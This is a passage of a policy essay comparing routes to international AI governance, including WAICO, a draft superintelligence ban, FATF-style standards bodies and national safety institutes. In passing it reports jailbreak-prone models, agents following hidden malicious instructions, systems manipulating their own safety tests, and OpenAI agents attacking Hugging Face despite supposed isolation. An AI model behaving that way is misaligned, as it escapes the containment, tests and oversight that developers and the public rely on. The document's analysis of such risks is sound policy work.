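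| Membership | Open to any state the Council approves | 38 signatories; China and Russia have approved the agreement at home |

On paper, WAICO now scores four or five, depending on whether a list of funding sources counts as a budget, which would put it level with the AI Act or one point behind. But the European Union can fine companies that break the AI Act, while WAICO had no known secretary-general. WAICO's score rose from one to at least four on the day of the signing, before the organisation could do anything new, so the score measures how complete an institution's rules are and is a poor guide to its power.

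### Why a frontier developer would listen

WAICO adds no legal authority over any frontier AI developer, even if every signatory ratifies. China is the only signatory that is home to companies near the frontier, and it can already regulate them under its own laws. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based in the United States, which has not joined.

WAICO could gain some influence in other ways. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), the researcher Veronika Blablová writes that WAICO seems mostly to group together AI projects that China already runs with individual countries. She thinks standards may spread more through the technology members adopt than through official documents. In the same collection, Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 similarly argues that an institution that trains officials and brings governments together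 can gradually change what they regard as normal practice.

Blablová also notes that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safety rules, than comparable Western ones. WAICO's members are potential customers for those models. If the Council set up a working group on testing, and members bought only models that passed its tests, Chinese developers would have a commercial reason to improve them. This leverage would depend on governments turning down cheap technology that many of them joined WAICO to obtain.

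WAICO shows that a treaty on AI can go from proposal to signature within a year. China led the process, the members risked little, and no state had to let outsiders into its companies. An inspectorate or a ban would require much more from the states whose consent matters most.

### What an inspectorate would inspect

In 2023, OpenAI cofounders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for an IAEA for superintelligence. This international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed and secured their models. Companies could build what they liked below that threshold, and individual countries would decide questions such as what an AI may say.

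IAEA inspections are partly accounting. A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the records with what they measure. They use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved the material between visits. They pay particular attention to amounts large enough for a bomb, which the agency puts at about 8 kilograms for most plutonium.

AI chips are the nearest equivalent to nuclear material. They are physical objects, a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones, and training a frontier model takes many thousands of them. An inspectorate could register the chips, count them in data centres and check what they were used for. But a finished model is a file that a thief can copy in minutes, and no inspector could count the copies. The inspectorate could do much less once a model had leaked or its developer had published it, so it would have to concentrate on training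 and security.

The United States and China would both have to ratify the treaty for such an agency to cover most frontier development. The agency would also need cooperation from the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and from Taiwan, which makes most of the leading chips. Most governments don't recognise Taiwan as a state, a problem the IAEA has dealt with before. It expelled Taiwan's government in the early 1970s but has continued to inspect Taiwan's nuclear facilities under arrangements that involve the United States.

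### What a ban would prohibit

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform all humans at almost every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported doing it. Tens of thousands of people signed within days, but the statement was too short to explain how a ban would work.

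A treaty to prevent superintelligence would have to restrict the steps that might lead to it, because there is no superintelligence to inspect yet. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published a draft agreement that would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and put smaller runs, down to 10²², under monitoring. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, twenty times the limit. The agreement would let people keep using existing models that were judged safe.

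The draft would also require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to move to a monitored site. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a company might achieve 40 per cent of that in practice. Sixteen of them would then do about 2 × 10²³ calculations in a year, so someone with that many unregistered chips would need about five years to reach the limit.

But researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same hardware. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the computing power language models need to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. After three years at that rate, 10²⁴ calculations would achieve what took about 2.3 × 10²⁵ at the start, slightly more than GPT-4's estimated total. The draft therefore also bans research that would make training much more efficient or the agreement harder to verify. This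 ban addresses a real weakness, but enforcing it means policing research as well as hardware, and a government could hide a small research group far more easily than a large data centre.

The draft relies on a coalition led by the United States and China. A ban without them would be much easier to obtain but would achieve far less. In July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons after a few weeks of formal negotiations, and it entered into force in January 2021. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. Supporters of such treaties argue that they stigmatise a weapon even among governments that stay outside. The 1997 landmine ban may have had this effect on the United States, which never joined but sharply limited its own use of landmines for many years. Stigma would stop a developer racing to build superintelligence only if that developer cared a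 great deal about its reputation.

### Could anyone verify compliance?

An inspector would have to find out whether a state has large data centres that it hasn't declared, and what the declared ones are doing. The sites are hard to hide because the largest use hundreds of megawatts of electricity, and satellites can see their buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. Chip sales, customs records and whistleblowers provide further evidence.

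It is much harder to see what happens inside, because a company may use the same chips to train a new model in the morning and answer customers' questions in the afternoon. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on, and that developers keep records of their training runs. Inspectors could later rerun parts of the training to check that the recorded runs had produced the snapshots. If a developer left out a large run, inspectors might find a snapshot that matched none of its records.

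In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues examined a wider range of verification methods and concluded that states could eventually combine six largely independent ones, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and interviews with staff. But engineers still had to build or test many of these technologies. An agreement signed now would have to start with visits, paperwork and electricity meters, which might catch a large violation but could easily miss a modest one.

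Companies and governments also fear that inspectors will steal their secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention partly addresses this fear. One member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another's site, but the host may cover sensitive equipment and negotiate which areas the inspectors enter. No state has ever requested one, so this compromise is untested in the cases where mistrust would be greatest.

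A treaty can be useful without perfect verification, but it needs a good chance of catching cheats before they gain a decisive advantage. Hiding a few nuclear bombs from inspectors doesn't enable a state to defeat a rival that has thousands. But if a single secret training run could produce a superintelligence, even a small risk of missing it might be unacceptable. People who think progress will be gradual have less reason to worry about one missed run, but many of them also see less need for a ban.

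### Would the United States and China agree?

The simplest objection to both proposals is that the two governments they most need don't want them. Trump has rejected any international scheme, and even a president who supported a treaty would normally need two-thirds of the Senate, or 67 votes if every senator took part. In 1999, the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a treaty banning all nuclear tests. A president can sometimes use an agreement that needs only a majority in both houses of Congress, but opponents would surely challenge its use to limit a major industry.

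China can ratify treaties more easily, as WAICO showed, but its government has its own reasons to refuse. The United States has far more computing power, and a freeze might make that lead permanent, as Moscow feared the Baruch Plan would. China is also promoting models that anyone can download. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues in the CEIAS collection that China hopes to make such models the global default. A rule requiring developers to keep their most capable models secure would conflict with that strategy.

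Supporters of a treaty reply that rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a class of missiles and to station inspectors outside each other's factories, so neither had to trust the other. A treaty on AI could also take effect only after both rivals had ratified it, so that neither would have to stop alone.

This eases the fear of being cheated more than it weakens the wish to win. The missile treaty removed weapons that each side thought it could do without, whereas AI promises both economic growth and military power. The two governments would give that up only if they believed that neither could control what it was building. The UN panel's findings on loss of control support that belief, but experts still disagree widely about when AI systems might become powerful enough to threaten everyone. Such a treaty is therefore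 unlikely within the next few years unless an accident or new evidence changes both governments' minds.

### Starting before ratification

Lawyers have found several ways to start work under a treaty before it binds its members. These can save years if governments have already agreed on the substance.

#### Provisional application

Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states can agree to apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force. Syria, for example, did this with the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. On 21 August, a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened air strikes. On 14 September, Syria applied to join the convention and promised to follow it at once, a month before the convention entered into force for Syria. Inspectors arrived in Damascus on 1 October, 41 days after the attack.

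By the following June, Syria had handed over the chemical weapons it had declared. But it had not declared everything, and investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin again in 2017. Provisional application got inspectors into the country quickly, but it did not ensure a full declaration. The inspectors also came from an organisation that already had laboratories and trained staff, which a new AI inspectorate would lack.

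A treaty can bind a government that has only agreed to apply it provisionally. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994, agreed to apply it provisionally and never ratified it. In 2014, an arbitration tribunal ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion under the treaty to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. That case may make governments careful about what they apply provisionally. For AI, they could start with reporting incidents and registering large data centres. A US president could probably apply such duties provisionally only as far as existing law allowed.

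#### Preparatory commissions

States that sign a treaty can create a temporary body to hire staff, write procedures and buy equipment while they wait for ratifications, as the IAEA's founders did. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and needed 65 ratifications. Its preparatory commission met in The Hague the next month and spent four years writing inspection rules and training inspectors. The convention entered into force on 29 April 1997. Because inspectors had already been trained, the first inspections could take place that June.

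The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a much stricter condition. It cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and the United States, China, India and North Korea are among those that still have not. Its preparatory commission has therefore been in place for thirty years. In that time it has built more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detect explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, but the commission can't send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty enters into force.

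A preparatory commission for AI could do some of the most useful work early, by testing monitoring devices in data centres whose owners volunteered, training inspectors and designing a register of chips. The verification methods that Baker and colleagues studied need this sort of trial anyway. But the commission would lack one advantage of the test-ban network. An underground nuclear explosion sends shock waves across borders whether or not the country responsible cooperates. A training run gives off heat and uses a lot of electricity, but neither shows what the model can do.

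#### Framework treaties

A framework treaty leaves the difficult limits to later protocols, and the ozone treaties show how quickly protocols can follow. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed countries to protect the ozone layer but set no limits on the chemicals destroying it. The Montreal Protocol added limits in September 1987 and entered into force sixteen months later.

A framework convention can still be slow. Magliveras reported in August 2026 that no state had ratified the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, almost two years after it opened for signature. Five years after the climate convention, governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol, which did not enter into force until 2005. Leaders may also sign the general treaty, announce a success and never return to negotiate the limits it left for later.

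Members of the Montreal Protocol can vote to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the new limits bind all of them without another round of ratification. A similar rule would be especially useful in a protocol on AI, because members could lower its computing threshold as training became more efficient. They would still have to agree on the first threshold. In the ozone talks, DuPont, the largest American producer of the chemicals, came out in favour of international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell substitutes, but frontier developers have no comparable substitute for computing power.

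## Can governments create a standards body by declaration and enforce its rules through trade?

Frontier AI developers have no substitute for computing power, so the countries that supply it have leverage over them and could use that leverage without a treaty. The usual model for a standards body created without a treaty is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering. Governments founded it by political declaration and gave it no power to inspect banks, yet about 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its rules. In December 2026, Robert Trager, a political scientist at Oxford, proposed a similar body for AI in the magazine Foreign Affairs. He thinks governments could set it up within months.

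### How FATF started

In July 1989, G7 leaders meeting in Paris used one paragraph of their economic declaration to set up a task force to work out how to stop the cocaine trade from sending huge sums of dirty money through ordinary banks. Its first sixteen members were the G7 countries, eight other governments and the European Commission. By April 1990 the task force had published forty recommendations on matters such as which acts to make crimes, how banks should identify customers and how police in different countries should work together.

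FATF took much longer to put pressure on countries that ignored the recommendations. Members spent the early 1990s evaluating each other. In September 1996 they warned banks to be careful with business from Turkey, a member that still had no law against money laundering, and Turkey's parliament passed one that November. In June 2000 FATF published its first list of uncooperative countries and territories, which named fifteen, including Russia, Israel and the Philippines. FATF later gave the Philippines until 30 September 2001 to pass a law against money laundering or face sanctions, and the country's president signed one on 29 September.

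IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, by a former OECD official, cites FATF as an example of how fast governments can move. That is fair for FATF's first nine months, but the lists that gave it much of its influence came eleven years after its founding. An AI body could probably go faster, because it could copy a method that FATF had to invent. Once established, FATF could also revise its rules quickly. In late October 2001, seven weeks after the September 11 attacks, it adopted new rules on terrorist financing.

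### From a bad evaluation to a bank's decision

FATF's method has five steps:

1. Members agree on the recommendations by consensus, and each government writes them into its own laws.
2. Officials from other countries evaluate the result. They grade compliance with each of the forty recommendations and, since a reform in 2013, also judge eleven outcomes, such as whether prosecutors actually convict money launderers. They read the laws, then visit for about two weeks to question regulators, police and banks.
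3. A country with poor grades gets about a year to improve. In the round of evaluations that began in 2014, one of the two lowest grades on twenty recommendations was enough to start this review.
4. If the country makes too little progress, FATF puts it on the "grey list" and agrees a plan of reforms with its government.
5. FATF reserves the "black list" for the most serious cases. It asks all countries to check business with them more closely and, in the worst cases, to restrict it. In 2025 the black list consisted of Iran, Myanmar and North Korea.

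Many banks avoid grey-listed countries, even though FATF does not tell them to. Most international payments in dollars pass through banks in the United States, so a foreign bank needs a relationship with one of them to clear its customers' dollar payments. Trager explains that a bank may lose this relationship and pay billions in fines if it mishandles a risky customer. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for breaking US sanctions, and New York's regulator barred it from clearing some kinds of dollar payment for a year.

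Most banks would not take that risk for a small country's business, so they charge more or leave. RUSI's *FATF Has Declared War on Fraud* (2026) notes that grey-listing can deter investment and raise the cost of banking with other economies. FATF's members decide which countries are risky, but banks act on the decision in large part because they fear American regulators.

### How much does listing change?

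Researchers disagree about how much an FATF listing affects a country's financial flows. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki (2016) studied payments between countries from 2004 to 2014 and found that grey-listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad after listing, although the number they sent did not change. In a 2021 IMF working paper covering 89 emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average. Balakina and colleagues (2017) found that listing had no general effect on international banking flows.

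The IMF estimate should be read with caution because governments with weak institutions are more likely both to be listed and to lose investors for other reasons. Statistical controls can't fully separate the effect of listing from those other reasons. Comparing payments between the same pair of countries before and after a listing deals with this problem better. That comparison showed a smaller effect, but it counted payments and didn't measure their size.

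The evidence that listing changes laws is stronger. The political scientist Julia Morse (2019) compared how soon listed and unlisted countries made it a crime to finance terrorism, and found that listing sped this up. By FATF's own count in 2022, 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 per cent in 2012.

The effect on crime seems to be much smaller. Ronald Pol (2020) estimated that policies against money laundering take less than 0.1 per cent of criminals' money. Criminal income is hard to measure, so his figures for it were rough, but even a tenfold error would leave the share below 1 per cent.

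### Who bears the cost?

The banks' caution often harms ordinary people in poor countries. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the accounts of many money-transfer companies, including Dahabshiil, which Somalis abroad used to send money to their families.

Governments can also use FATF's standards against their critics. In December 2020 Turkey passed a law that lets its interior minister suspend charity officials whom prosecutors have charged with terrorism offences. Turkey presented the law as a response to FATF, and human rights groups objected. An AI body could face the same problem if a government cited the body's safety standards to justify controlling what chatbots tell people about politics.

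Critics also accuse FATF of going easy on its most powerful members. None of the fifteen places on its first list was a FATF member, and it has never listed a G7 country. It has since grey-listed some members, including Iceland, Turkey and South Africa, and in October 2024 it changed its criteria to focus on richer countries with larger financial sectors.

### Trager's proposal for AI

Trager wants governments to found the AI body through a declaration at a summit or ministerial meeting. Its members would agree on safety standards, and the body would certify countries whose laws met them. Like FATF, which evaluates governments and leaves banks to national regulators, it would not certify companies.

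The standards could forbid developing models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure. They could also require governments to make developers accept monitoring and outside safety tests. Trager is also concerned about AI systems that build their own successors with little human involvement. Governments would have to ensure that this happened only under strict supervision and that people could stop it.

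Members would enforce the standards through trade. They could refuse AI products and services from companies whose supply chains run through poorly regulated countries. They could also stop selling those countries advanced chips, cloud computing (processing power rented over the internet) and the most capable models. Trager suggests that the Netherlands could withhold the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips, Germany its optical equipment, and South Korea its memory chips. Japan and Taiwan could withhold materials for making chips. Members could also reward countries that complied.

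Trager expects the United States and China to join, especially if their trading partners do, but the countries that called for control of frontier models in September could start without them. Those countries include Germany and the Netherlands, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026), so two of the five suppliers Trager names have already agreed to explore an international body.

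His claim that this would take months is plausible for founding the body. If FATF is a guide, the first standards could follow within a year. Trade restrictions would take longer, because the body would first have to evaluate countries, and many members would need new import and export laws.

### The 2023 version

Trager had worked out much of this three years earlier with eleven coauthors, two of them from Microsoft. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would also certify countries. It proposed that governments agree on the body's structure within six months of a summit, but left open whether the body should belong to the United Nations, be an independent non-profit or bring governments and companies together.

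Under the proposal, a certified country's laws could require licences for models trained with more than about 10²⁴ calculations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty sets its upper limit at the same number of calculations, so a training run that needed a licence under the proposal would be illegal under the treaty.

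The import rule in the 2023 paper covers goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, even if the AI was only used to develop the product. A car might break the rule if its engineers had designed the brakes with a model from an uncertified country. Customs officers could not see this by inspecting the car, so they would have to rely on the manufacturer's records.

The paper proposes that a country could keep its own certificate only if it enforced the trade restrictions against uncertified countries. Members of an agreement are normally tempted to let others do the punishing. Under this rule, a member that kept selling chips to an uncertified country would risk its own access to certified markets. Trager and colleagues concede that if a few important markets left, others could follow until the duty became only a request. In the 2026 article, Trager describes refusing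 to trade as something members could do when the body asked, which makes the arrangement easier to join but also easier to ignore.

Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues as evidence that trade makes agreements work. The review found that trade and finance treaties usually achieved their aims, while most other treaties did not. But a treaty about trade is different from a safety agreement that uses trade as a punishment, so this finding supports their argument less than it seems to. The argument gets better support from the review's finding that enforcement was the only design choice with the potential to make the other treaties more effective.

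### Following one country through

Suppose a country has a single frontier developer. Its parliament requires outside safety tests, but its regulator lets the developer skip them to release a model sooner. Evaluators notice, and when the country misses its deadline to improve, the standards body withdraws the country's certificate. Like most countries, it has no advanced chip factories and buys its chips from American companies.

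| Who acts | What they refuse to trade | Effect on the country | What they lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Finished chips and cloud services | Severe over time | Sales to the developer |
| Taiwan | Manufacture of advanced chips | Severe if the country designs its own chips | Factory orders |
| South Korea | Memory for AI chips | Small, because the country buys finished chips | Very little |
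| Netherlands, Germany and Japan | Machines, optics and materials for making chips | Almost none without chip factories | Almost nothing |
| Customer states | The developer's models and products built on them | Immediate loss of revenue | A service their companies may depend on |

Withholding the Dutch machines, Trager's first example, would make no difference to this country. An American refusal to sell chips would matter a great deal, but it would take longer to hurt than the loss of customers, since the developer's existing chips would keep working and might be enough to train its next model.

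Suppose the developer earns $10 billion a year, 60 per cent of it abroad, and half of those foreign sales are in the body's member countries. An import ban would cost it $3 billion a year. If the safety tests cost it three months of sales each year, or $2.5 billion, it would do better to accept them. But if member countries accounted for only a third of its foreign sales, the ban would cost $2 billion and it would do better to skip the tests. The body's power over a developer therefore depends heavily on the share of the developer's sales made in member countries.

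The ban would also cause problems for customer states. A hospital that had built its software on the banned model would have to replace it, and its government would come under pressure to make exceptions. Some buyers would evade the ban by using the model through a company in a third country. If the developer had published the model for anyone to download, an import ban could hardly work.

The country might also complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rulings on a US shrimp ban are a close precedent. The United States banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges objected that the United States had treated countries unequally, but in 2001 they accepted a revised scheme. An AI body's members would have a stronger legal case if they applied the same tests to everyone, including each other.

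### Is there an equivalent of dollar clearing?

Computing power is the best candidate, and most of it is American. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), China has roughly 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and the European Union about 5 per cent. The United States therefore holds much the same position in AI as in finance. An AI body with American support could put real pressure on the imaginary country. Without that support, the members' strongest leverage would be over countries that make chips.

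Even with American support, denying a developer new chips would hurt it more slowly than denying a bank access to dollars. A bank has to clear payments every day, whereas a chip lasts for years after delivery. A cloud provider can cut off a customer overnight, but this wouldn't affect a developer that owns its data centres.

Banks also have more reason to enforce FATF's lists than companies would have to enforce an AI list. Banks act on them to protect themselves, and often go further than FATF asks. A company that stopped selling to a country on an AI list would lose money and gain nothing, unless its government would otherwise punish it. Governments would therefore have to do much more of the enforcement themselves.

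Supplier states may not want to enforce a standards body's rules through trade. In June 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington to join Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on chip and AI supply chains. On the same visit, he lobbied against the Match Act, a bill that would let the US government limit sales and servicing of some Dutch chipmaking machines in China (IO+, *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row*, 2026). ASML, which makes the machines, is the most valuable listed company in the Netherlands (Gore-Langton, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, 2026), and more than a third of its 2024 sales went to China.

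The Dutch government objected partly because Washington would make the decision, so the Dutch might accept limits they had helped to write, though they would still want to know what other members were giving up. The Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* reports that European governments take different positions on China and worry that a deal with Beijing could change any US policy. It also warns that exported AI technology often reaches China despite the controls.

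### Would members list the United States or China?

FATF's record suggests that member governments would hesitate to list the United States. In 2016, FATF's evaluators gave the country the lowest grade for recording who really owns American companies, but FATF never put it on the grey list. Congress passed a law in January 2021 requiring companies to report their owners, and FATF raised the grade in 2024. A year later, the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting. FATF has also been cautious with Russia. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not put Russia on the grey list or the black list, despite Ukraine's repeated requests.

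The global minimum tax is a better test of whether other countries can discipline the United States through their own markets. Under a 2021 OECD agreement, large companies were to pay at least 15 per cent tax, and other countries could collect it if a company's home country didn't. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal as soon as he returned to office in January 2025. Members of Congress then drafted a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that used the rule against American companies, and that June the other G7 governments agreed to exempt American companies from the rule.

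A government that voted to list the United States over AI could expect similar retaliation and might lose access to the best models. In June 2026, Washington made Anthropic block foreigners from its most advanced models for a time. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr are more hopeful about countries acting together. They suggest that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU make access to their combined markets depend on safety tests and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). American developers could not easily give up so many customers. But the coalition would have to hold together if Washington offered some members better terms.

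The US government might also refuse to join in the first place, given Trump's rejection of international schemes. At the UN Security Council in September, it wanted cooperation to focus on sharing best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry by international agreement when it can choose to regulate at home.

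Another obstacle, according to Chatham House, is that China can't accept outsiders' access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Trager's plan partly avoids this problem by keeping foreign inspectors out of companies. But the Chinese government may well see restrictions on chip sales as disguised American policy. In Global Times' *Netherlands moves to join US-led 'Pax Silica'*, Yang Chengyu of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences described existing controls as turning into a long-term bloc. Members of an AI body would also struggle to threaten China with the loss of chips that it already can't buy. Offering to relax some controls in exchange for better regulation might be more effective, but the United States would have to agree.

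Some designs would make it even harder to act against the United States. SCSP, an American think tank, proposes a body with FATF-style peer review in which governments hold two-thirds of the votes and non-state members the rest. Each government's share would depend on how many of the leading AI companies it hosted. If six out of ten of those companies were American and every company had an equal vote, the US government would hold 40 per cent of all votes and American companies another 20 per cent.

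### Can outsiders check the rules without inspecting developers?

Trager points out that laws are public, so evaluators would not need to go to California to find out whether the US government makes companies report AI incidents. Reading the law would show what it requires, but it would not have revealed the lax regulator in the imaginary country, which had a good law.

FATF's 2022 review found that about half of countries had the laws they needed to identify the real owners of companies, but only 9 per cent were doing it effectively. For their 2014 book *Global Shell Games*, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 firms around the world that set up companies, to test whether they would ask for identification. Almost half of the replies did not ask for proper identification, and firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than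 firms in rich countries such as the United States.

Testers could do something similar with AI by buying access to a released model and checking whether it helped with dangerous requests. They couldn't do this with a model that a developer was still testing or using only internally, and such models caused the incidents of summer 2026. Trager also proposes collecting data from companies that supply computing power and having leading developers share information directly. A cloud company can report that a customer has started a very large training run, but Google, for example, trains its models in its own data centres and would be reporting on itself.

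In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed leaving inspections to national regulators because they thought international inspectors would probably learn technical secrets that could then spread. That is a good reason, but foreign evaluators could still examine a regulator's work without seeing a model. They could ask how many tests it had ordered, which models had failed and what the developers had to change. If a regulator had never delayed a release, evaluators would have reason to look more closely.

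Shlomit Wagman, a former chair of FATF's risk group, wants the United States and China to agree in advance on warning signs that would make both slow down. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) suggests AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, systems manipulating their own safety tests, and unusual jumps in chip use. Outsiders might spot a jump in chip use, but evidence of manipulated tests would mostly be in the developer's own records. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and would settle for making cheating risky and expensive.

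In May, she had argued in Fortune (2026) that finance is a better comparison for AI than nuclear weapons, because private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure all over the world. This is a strong argument for regulating through national governments, but in its latest round FATF plans to evaluate each country only about once every six years. An AI body would need to evaluate countries much more often, because AI tests go out of date quickly.

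### Altman's forum and the scientists' letter

At the G7 summit in Evian, France, in June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman proposed an international forum on standards for advanced models. The United States might lead it, and democratic countries would take part, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*. Altman's colleague Chris Lehane hoped the standards would help countries keep access to frontier models. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired.

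The G7 leaders also discussed letting "trusted partners" outside the United States use advanced American models, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The recent restriction on Anthropic's models had made access urgent. OpenAI chief Sam Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," according to TAG24's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman urges G7 leaders to "not cede responsibilities"*.

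Governments could set up a US-led forum quickly, and it would have the leverage that Trager's body might lack. But the US government would control that leverage. It could withhold models from a partner that failed to meet the standards, while partners would have much less to withhold if an American developer failed to meet them. OpenAI would also benefit commercially from an arrangement that kept foreign markets open. Partner governments would have the best chance of getting something in return, such as test results and incident reports, if they negotiated for it before agreeing to join.

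In October 2026, about 400 scientists signed a letter calling for an international body with a narrower task, which would be to set standards for containing AI systems and keep records of incidents. The attack on Hugging Face shows why both might help, since OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated when they carried it out. A containment standard could specify how developers cut a system off from the internet during tests, who monitors it and who can shut it down. Outside engineers could check many of these measures without learning how the developer trained its model.

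Good incident records would be harder to obtain, because developers would have to report their own failures. They would probably do so reliably only if national laws required it or they trusted the body not to use honest reports against them. Neither task needs trade restrictions at the start, so governments could give both to a small secretariat by declaration and add evaluations and restrictions later. FATF similarly wrote its recommendations ten years before it published its first list.

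## What can national agencies and the links between them do?

A single government can create an agency without negotiating with anyone abroad, whereas even a small international secretariat for AI incident records would need several governments to agree on a declaration. A national agency's legal powers usually stop at the border, but so few countries host frontier developers that a decision by one of their governments can affect users worldwide. Agencies in countries without frontier developers, however good their staff, depend on access that somebody else can withdraw.

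### How Britain built AISI

In March 2023 the British government said it would set up a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. It committed £100 million on 24 April, and in June it appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to run the taskforce. Hogarth later wrote that the department had only one frontier AI researcher when he arrived. He published a first progress report in September. On 2 November, 192 days after the government committed the money, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak relaunched the taskforce at the Bletchley summit as the AI Safety Institute. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

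Ministers could move this fast because they needed no new law. The taskforce was part of an existing ministry, which supplied its money, offices and legal status. It could pay specialists much more than ordinary civil servants earn. By 2025 AISI had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes it as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. In 2024 the US Congress gave AISI's American counterpart up to $10 million.

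Getting access to the models took longer than hiring people to test them. In June 2023 Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised the taskforce "early or priority access". The following April, Politico reported that most leading developers had not yet let AISI test a model before release. Anthropic then let AISI test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024, a year after the promise. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic cofounder, confirmed the test that August.

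AISI's access still depends on voluntary agreements. In return, developers get the help of testers who have time, security clearances and knowledge of weapons that a company may lack. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both described weaknesses that AISI had found in their safeguards and the changes they had made as a result. But companies have their own reasons to fix such flaws, so by Hurd's test these changes are weak evidence of AISI's authority.

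### The American centre and the European office

The United States and the European Union set up their own agencies soon after Britain.

| | AISI (UK) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | March 2023 | November 2023 | 2023, during talks on the AI Act |
| Founding act | April 2023 | February 2024 | January 2024 |
| Start of work | June 2023 | February 2024 | June 2024 |
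| First report or guidance | September 2023 | July 2024 | February 2025 |
| First visible effect | June 2024, a test before release | August 2024, access agreements | August 2025, developers sign its code |
| Basis of its power over developers | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Statute |

The American agency began as the US AI Safety Institute, which took its priorities from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda that gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, though Jackson notes that these agreements were not legally binding. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The institute survived, but in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on national security and American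 competitiveness.

CAISI can do some of its work without anyone's permission. For example, anyone can download models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and CAISI published an evaluation of them in September 2025. In its tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks.

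The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. These include requirements that developers of the most powerful models assess severe risks and report serious incidents. The rules took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

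These powers took far longer to create than AISI did. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until more than five years later. Most developers adjusted before then. By August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral had signed a code of practice that explains how to comply with the rules. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

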